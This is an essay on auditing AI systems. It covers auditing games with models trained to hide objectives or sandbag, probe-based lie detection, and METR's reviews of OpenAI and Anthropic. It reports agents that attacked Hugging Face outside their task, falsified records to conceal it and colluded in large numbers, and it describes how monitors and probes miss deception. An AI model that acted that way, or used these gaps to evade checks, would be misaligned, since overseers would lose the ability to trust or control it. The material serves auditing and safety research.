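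OLMoTrace is therefore better for checking whether a model copied a passage, and influence functions are better for suggesting which documents shaped an answer that the model didn't copy. Outsiders can't use either to trace Claude's answer about Dallas, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights or training data.

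## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

Tracing an answer through a model's activations, or back to its training data, requires access that companies rarely give outsiders. To find out how much this access matters, researchers deliberately put a fault into a model, let auditors search for it with different tools, and count how often they succeed.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game with a model they had trained to secretly exploit its grader's biases. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the teams found it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send inputs and read outputs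 did not.

Some techniques from the game don't require access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

By itself, the game is weak evidence about access. Only one team was limited to inputs and outputs, and it may have differed from the others in skill or luck. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more.

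People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents replay it many times. In one attempt, an agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. Single agents found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts, partly because they tended to fixate on an early guess. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. The interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse on other models.

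### Fifty-six models and one automated investigator

Because a single model might happen to suit a particular auditing tool, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in some models by training on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

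The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly weak model by current standards. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor chose | 51.6% |
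| Chat, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

For the three most successful techniques, a second language model generated a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. All three count as black-box methods because they don't reveal weights or activations, but they require more control over the text than a chat window allows. An auditor who reports "black-box access" should say whether it included this control.

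Tools that read or changed activations helped with the easiest models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The same tools made the investigator slightly worse on models with the more effective training against confessing. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The honesty tool's low score shows how access can mislead. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time looking into them. In other cases the investigator failed to use good evidence that a tool had found. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code only to pass the tests. The tool picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more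 from the same tools.

### Games that include innocent models

In both of these experiments, every model was concealing something. A real auditor also has to avoid flagging models that conceal nothing. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on a test of it. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which ones did.

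In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise something, such as deception, from a model's activations. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

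Transcripts and prompts failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms over harmless habits the first team had added, such as double negatives. Training worked best, and training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a developer could use it to get a more accurate test score without learning whether the model had been sandbagging.

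*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an easier game at Anthropic, in which auditors did much better. Three of the five models in the game had learned to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of its conversations with the models, and a researcher then classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging obscured it.

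An automated auditor's results can also depend on its setup. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used an automated auditor to test whether coding models would cheat on impossible tasks. Other models graded the cheating from 1 to 10. When the researchers gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average score in one pairing of auditor and tested model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the score in another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark without the records had most of the same effect. Two auditors with identical access could therefore report very different levels of cheating by the same model.

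### Trading access for queries

Auditing games mostly compare one tool or team with another. Goyal and colleagues instead varied three resources together: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. This let them see whether an auditor could make up for less of one with more of another. They simulated the auditor with a neural network, or probe, trained on cases with known answers, and measured computing power by the network's size.

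Their first task was to estimate a fairness gap, using 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

This is the size of the risk difference in Galdon Clavell's checklist. With a reasonably large probe, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Seeing the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

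The gap in approval rates between two groups depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough of them. Suppose a model approves 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. If an auditor estimates the gap by testing two people from each group, the estimate will typically be off by about 49 percentage points. The typical error falls to about 10 points with 50 people from each group, and to about 1 point with 5,000.

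### Answers from a different input

The second task was to detect a dishonest developer. Suppose an auditor submits a woman's record that the bank's model would refuse, and the bank returns the approval that the model gave to a similar man. In the experiment, the substituted output came from the closest case with the opposite decision and a similar level of confidence.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With access only to the model's decisions, the probe's AUROC was about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Access to the numerical score behind each decision added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer added 0.06 and the first internal layer added 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input,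 so it probably retains more detail about the person whose record the model actually processed.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so the probe was still often wrong. An auditor with the weights wouldn't need the probe, because they could run the model on the woman's record and compare the results, provided the company had handed over the model it actually used. An auditor with no internal access could submit her record as an ordinary customer, as in the adversarial audits Galdon Clavell recommends, and see whether the answer changed.

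### Detecting lies

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the average AUROC.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
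|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts didn't quite make up for lacking the activations from one layer. But one layer was nearly always enough, since each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing one layer's activations, without any weights.

The trade-off between access and the number of transcripts varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who set access rules after testing only Gemma might give auditors of other models too little access.

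These scores apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.99 on new examples of that kind but averaged 0.67 on other kinds. When models gave wrong answers to questions whose answers might help someone cause harm, it scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More transcripts usually made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds of lie.

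The probe may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to deceive rather than lying itself. Among unfamiliar kinds of lies on Llama, it did best on models' false descriptions of themselves, which could also follow an instruction to lie. This is a serious problem for auditors, who can't know in advance what kind of lie a model might tell.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found even worse results on Mistral. They trained six types of probe and tested them on four sets of unfamiliar lies, and each type's average AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.48. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, a standard probe scored 0.14, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.86, but an auditor would need examples of such lies to know to reverse them. Probes trained on labelled examples from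 the same set as the test averaged 0.93, so the activations did contain the information, but the auditor needed the right examples to find it.

An auditor who suspects a particular kind of lie can choose a probe suited to it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the matches after seeing the results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that direct comparisons between probes and monitors that can't access activations have had mixed results.

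### Planted faults and natural ones

For their first two tasks, Goyal and colleagues used tiny classifiers and artificial data, and trained their probes on more than 1,000 other models with known answers. Someone auditing a single bank would have no comparable set of models. Their charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, but a real auditor couldn't tell which run was best without already knowing the answer.

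Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a more realistic test. They trained eight models on records of stroke patients and made 24 copies with one flaw each, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra could only request predictions, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Liu and Yang also gave it the weights of two unaltered neural networks. This barely improved its descriptions, which accounted for 95.1 percent of the variation in the networks' outputs with the weights and 94.7 percent without them.

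However, the prompt had named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to look for them found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed their test, mostly because they described real but small effects, and about 15 percent described something they couldn't find in the model at all. Another program could do this checking with further queries, so a person wouldn't have to sort through the whole list.

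Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, and suggest that such sandbagging may be harder to detect than the kind that arises by accident.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma was explaining a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the code returned numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs a and b. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

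The researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. This AI could use one of three tools for reading activations, including the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic developed. All three kinds of tool had helped in games with planted behaviours, but here none of them improved on reading the transcript alone. The tools' outputs often included both the cause and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

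The tools may still be useful for auditing, since an auditor may need them to notice a problem. But the test barred the AI from editing the prompt and running the model, because that would have given it the answer. A real auditor can do both with black-box access.

### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They also can't test the model separately from the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's gradients to search for failures more efficiently than by trial and error, and they can train the model further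 to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show.

The experiments support some of these points better than others. In the sandbagging game, further training exposed abilities that prompting had not revealed. The experiment with substituted answers supports the concern about dishonest developers. The case for reading activations is weaker. Reading them helped in some games, but often added nothing or gave the investigator false leads.

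Companies resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets and private information, according to Goyal and colleagues. Casper and colleagues cite Google, which said when lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The fairness results fit this view, but "always" is too strong. Testing inputs and outputs also carries some of the same risks, since outsiders have used it to work out details of models and extract training data.

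*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. This is an advantage over a graph or probe that only approximates the model, but the guarantee holds only if the company gives auditors the same answers it gives everyone else.

Developers can give auditors more access without letting them take the model away. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which an auditor can run any procedure on a model, including further training, but can't copy its weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room or under legal duties of confidentiality.

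Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate access, and that a company unwilling to share its model's internals could offer more queries instead. An auditor measuring a fairness gap should usually accept that offer, but one who suspects the company of substituting answers should not. In the researchers' experiment, when the probe saw only the decisions, 1,400 queries per model were no more useful than one.

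## Outside audits of the leading AI companies

An outside auditor usually needs a leading AI company's permission to see more of its models than customers can. METR, which tested how much models' written reasoning reveals, has reviewed both OpenAI and Anthropic on terms it negotiated with them. In August 2026 it reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents, and in October it assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR saw evidence in both cases that the public can't, so readers have to decide how far to trust METR as well as the company.

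### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers planned to spend two days at the company, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

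The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13, which OpenAI had chosen.

| Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. |
| What were their instructions? | To solve a benchmark task using only one specified weakness. Other agents later sent them requests too. |
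| What happened, and when? | Agents began using an unauthorised message board on July 8 and attacked Hugging Face on July 11. Most activity ended on July 12. |
| How did the agents reason? | They joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark was scored. |
| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all on a small scale. |
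| Did they work together? | Yes. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. |

Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was reasonable, but its answer was also the most likely to help the company because it attributes part of the behaviour to the test instead of the model.

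The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would help. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure. METR could therefore establish much about what the agents did in those weeks, but not why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, should try to trace such behaviour to specific training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause.

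### The evidence behind the answers

The investigators relied mainly on a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. The transcripts included the agents' full chains of thought instead of the summaries that customers see. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that this evidence was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check this larger set, METR took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

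This test was useful because it didn't depend on OpenAI's assurance that the records were complete. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. Comparing them would probably reveal a careless omission, but might miss an episode that a company had removed from both. METR saw no sign that OpenAI had done this.

The investigators couldn't query the internal model that most of the agents ran on. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The investigators therefore couldn't run what-if tests like those the reporters ran on Rotterdam's welfare model. For example, they could read an agent's stated reasons for joining the attack, but they couldn't change its instructions to see whether it would still join.

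The investigators also had too much to read themselves. Many transcripts contained several million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. Even if each had contained only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, three people reading full time would have needed more than ten years to read them all. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

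These analysis agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but acknowledged that they often had to defer to the model.

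METR's broad findings are more reliable than its account of the agents' motives. A person can count the agents in the records to check that hundreds joined the attack. The claim that they acted mainly to learn about the scoring depends on their chains of thought, which may leave out real influences and which another model selected and summarized.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to quote 30 passages from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR said that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

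METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote in a footnote that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. The footnote is unusually candid, but readers can't tell from it which passages would otherwise have been different.

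OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. METR hadn't seen that report beforehand or agreed to confirm its claims, so the investigation isn't an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

The October review concerned one of the reports that Anthropic regularly publishes on the risks from its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the second of these reports was 186 pages long and raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

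Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little expected harm. It also argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes. Other claims concern whether the company considered the right dangers and whether someone could have deliberately misaligned a model.

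METR tested the overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and didn't test the models or examine the underlying data.

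Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR therefore accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. This matters because models soon become more capable. If good safeguards had kept the risk low, they might also have protected against the next model. METR's judgement was instead based on the models' limited capabilities, so it gives little assurance about more capable models, and METR published it about three months after the period it covered.

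The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, so METR needed its permission to report this discrepancy publicly. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says the company's feedback changed none of its conclusions.

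An earlier review shows that such criticism can change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on whether its models might automate AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned revisions, and METR published an updated review that took them into account. METR also kept the original available and listed the differences between the two versions.

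### When the best evidence is secret

A larger study that METR published in November shows the limits of a redacted audit most clearly. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI.

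METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might have read it differently, but they can't assess it without access.

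Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and help other companies go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about.

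This is a plausible reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a second auditor bound by the same confidentiality rules. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but a company's agreement with its auditor is weak evidence that both are right. The finding wasn't clearly against Anthropic's interests, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and some investors might welcome faster progress.

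A companion study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who gave only an overall verdict on the risk would have missed this disagreement.

### Auditing the company as a whole

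These reviews covered one incident, two chapters of a company's reports and one trend. Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits, covering four categories of risk:

- people deliberately misusing AI, for example in cyberattacks
- AI systems behaving in unintended ways, through errors or by pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or user data, and tampering with them
- social harms that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

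For each category, the auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. The Hugging Face attack supports this approach. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an audit limited to OpenAI's products wouldn't have covered it.

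The proposal has four assurance levels.

| Assurance level | What the auditors take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company provides; conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum for all advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states, because auditors see more non-public information and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
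| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Little enough to rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the result | Not yet feasible |

The scale is older than METR's two reviews, so where they fall on it is a matter of judgement. The investigation at OpenAI seems to belong at AAL-1. Its use of full chains of thought and staff interviews would suit a higher level, but OpenAI supplied all the records and limited the questions to one incident. The October review of Anthropic is at most a weak AAL-1. It covered risks from the company's internal use of its models, which is broader than a product test, but relied entirely on Anthropic's own description of the evidence. METR's November study comes closer to AAL-2 because it had access to internal data, although it covered only a small part of what a full audit would.

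Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state its assumptions, so that its conclusions can lapse as a certificate does. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model is safe for internal use because it can't work unsupervised for more than a day. If the next version can work for a week, the conclusion no longer holds, even if nobody has found a new fault.

How often auditors should return depends on what they are checking. They could examine a company's governance periodically, since it changes slowly, and again after a serious incident or a new release. Software could monitor settings that change from day to day. This might help catch problems like the one Anthropic disclosed in its August report. According to ai.rud.is, a gap in one of the company's classifiers, which screen for dangerous uses, went unnoticed for 11 months. An annual audit might also have missed it for most of that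 time.

People from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions helped write the proposal. These organisations already carry out assessments and could gain work or influence if companies adopted it. That is a reason to want evidence of what stronger audits find and cost, though it doesn't undermine the case for them. The proposal recommends pilots of AAL-3 and later AAL-4, which could supply some of that evidence.

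### The White House Accord and evaluators inside Anthropic

Several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The pledge leaves each company a lot of room to decide which auditors or evaluators it works with, what they see and what they can publish.

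Companies and evaluators were still negotiating these points in October. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On October 14 METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

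The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
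| Middle | More internal information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
| Highest | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. These terms are clearly better than those for the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked entirely. They could support an audit at AAL-2 if METR uses its access to check the company's statements instead of only reading more of them. The experiments with planted faults suggest that extra access doesn't help much unless auditors know how to use it.

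*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the supervision of large banks, where regulators place permanent examiners. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily access better than their powers. Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, whereas a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss its examiners.

### Independence and pay

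*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR isn't independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would require METR to withdraw from this kind of auditing because of conflicts of interest.

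Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. The company's promise not to veto findings addresses part of the objection, but METR still lacks authority. If METR published something damaging and Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could tell the public but couldn't make the company let it back in.

METR's record is some evidence that it can be a useful check despite its ties to AI companies. It found that Anthropic's February report didn't support its own conclusion, disputed much of the reasoning in the August report and disclosed how much the company had redacted in November. This doesn't show that METR reports everything a more distant auditor would. The footnote about its relationships with companies suggests that such ties are a real concern even when an auditor is trying to be honest.

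Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments. It does accept free use of companies' models, which it valued at about $400,000 for the investigation at OpenAI. It used these credits to analyse OpenAI's records, so they weren't ordinary income. But METR couldn't have done the work in six days without them, and it can't do any work of this kind unless companies give it access, so it depends on them operationally even if not financially.

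Most auditors can't live on donations, and the obvious alternative is for the audited company to pay. But an AI company could then look for an auditor with an easy test, and auditors who wanted its business would have a reason to provide one. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that put together mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and a bank that disliked one agency's view could go to another. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

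The comparison with credit ratings is imperfect because a rating forecasts whether a borrower will repay, while much of an AI audit concerns facts that a second auditor could check, such as whether a safeguard was switched on. Companies also pay their financial auditors, and countries manage the conflict of interest with professional rules and oversight instead of banning the fees. The argument for letting AI companies pay for audits is that they have the money and create the need, so the supply of audits could grow with the industry.

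Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for an auditor. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

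California lawmakers proposed two other approaches in 2025. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. The original text of SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI products, and would give developers some legal protection if a certified product caused harm. Registration makes auditors easier to hold responsible, but companies could still choose a lenient one. Legal protection would give companies a strong incentive to get certified, along with more reason to choose a lenient certifier. A legal duty to obtain an audit also achieves little if nobody enforces it, as happened with New York City's law on hiring software.

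### Too few auditors

Strict independence rules could make qualified auditors harder to find. The people who best understand how advanced models are trained and tested have often worked at AI companies or know people who do. A two-year waiting period would reduce conflicts of interest but also keep former employees from auditing while their knowledge was most current. Auditing firms from other industries have fewer ties to the developers, but they may not know how a model can behave well in a test and differently in use.

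The number of auditors already limits outside audits. Three investigators handled the OpenAI incident, and six evaluators now work inside Anthropic. Placing a team of six in each of the six companies named as signatories of the Accord would take 36 people, not counting auditors for the many companies that build products on their models. AI agents can help a small team do more, as they did for METR at OpenAI, but the investigators there had to trust analysis that they knew was often unreliable.

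Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities, legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith, and audit teams drawn from several organisations. For example, a security firm could check how a company protects its models while biologists examine its tests for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's work with SecureBio on the chemical and biological chapter of its risk report is a small step in this direction, although SecureBio still needs the company's approval to publish.

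Companies could also make better use of existing auditors. The investigators at OpenAI had to return twice, partly because the first transcripts they received were incomplete. If companies kept complete records in a standard form and agreed on the terms of access before an incident, auditors could spend more of their time examining the evidence.
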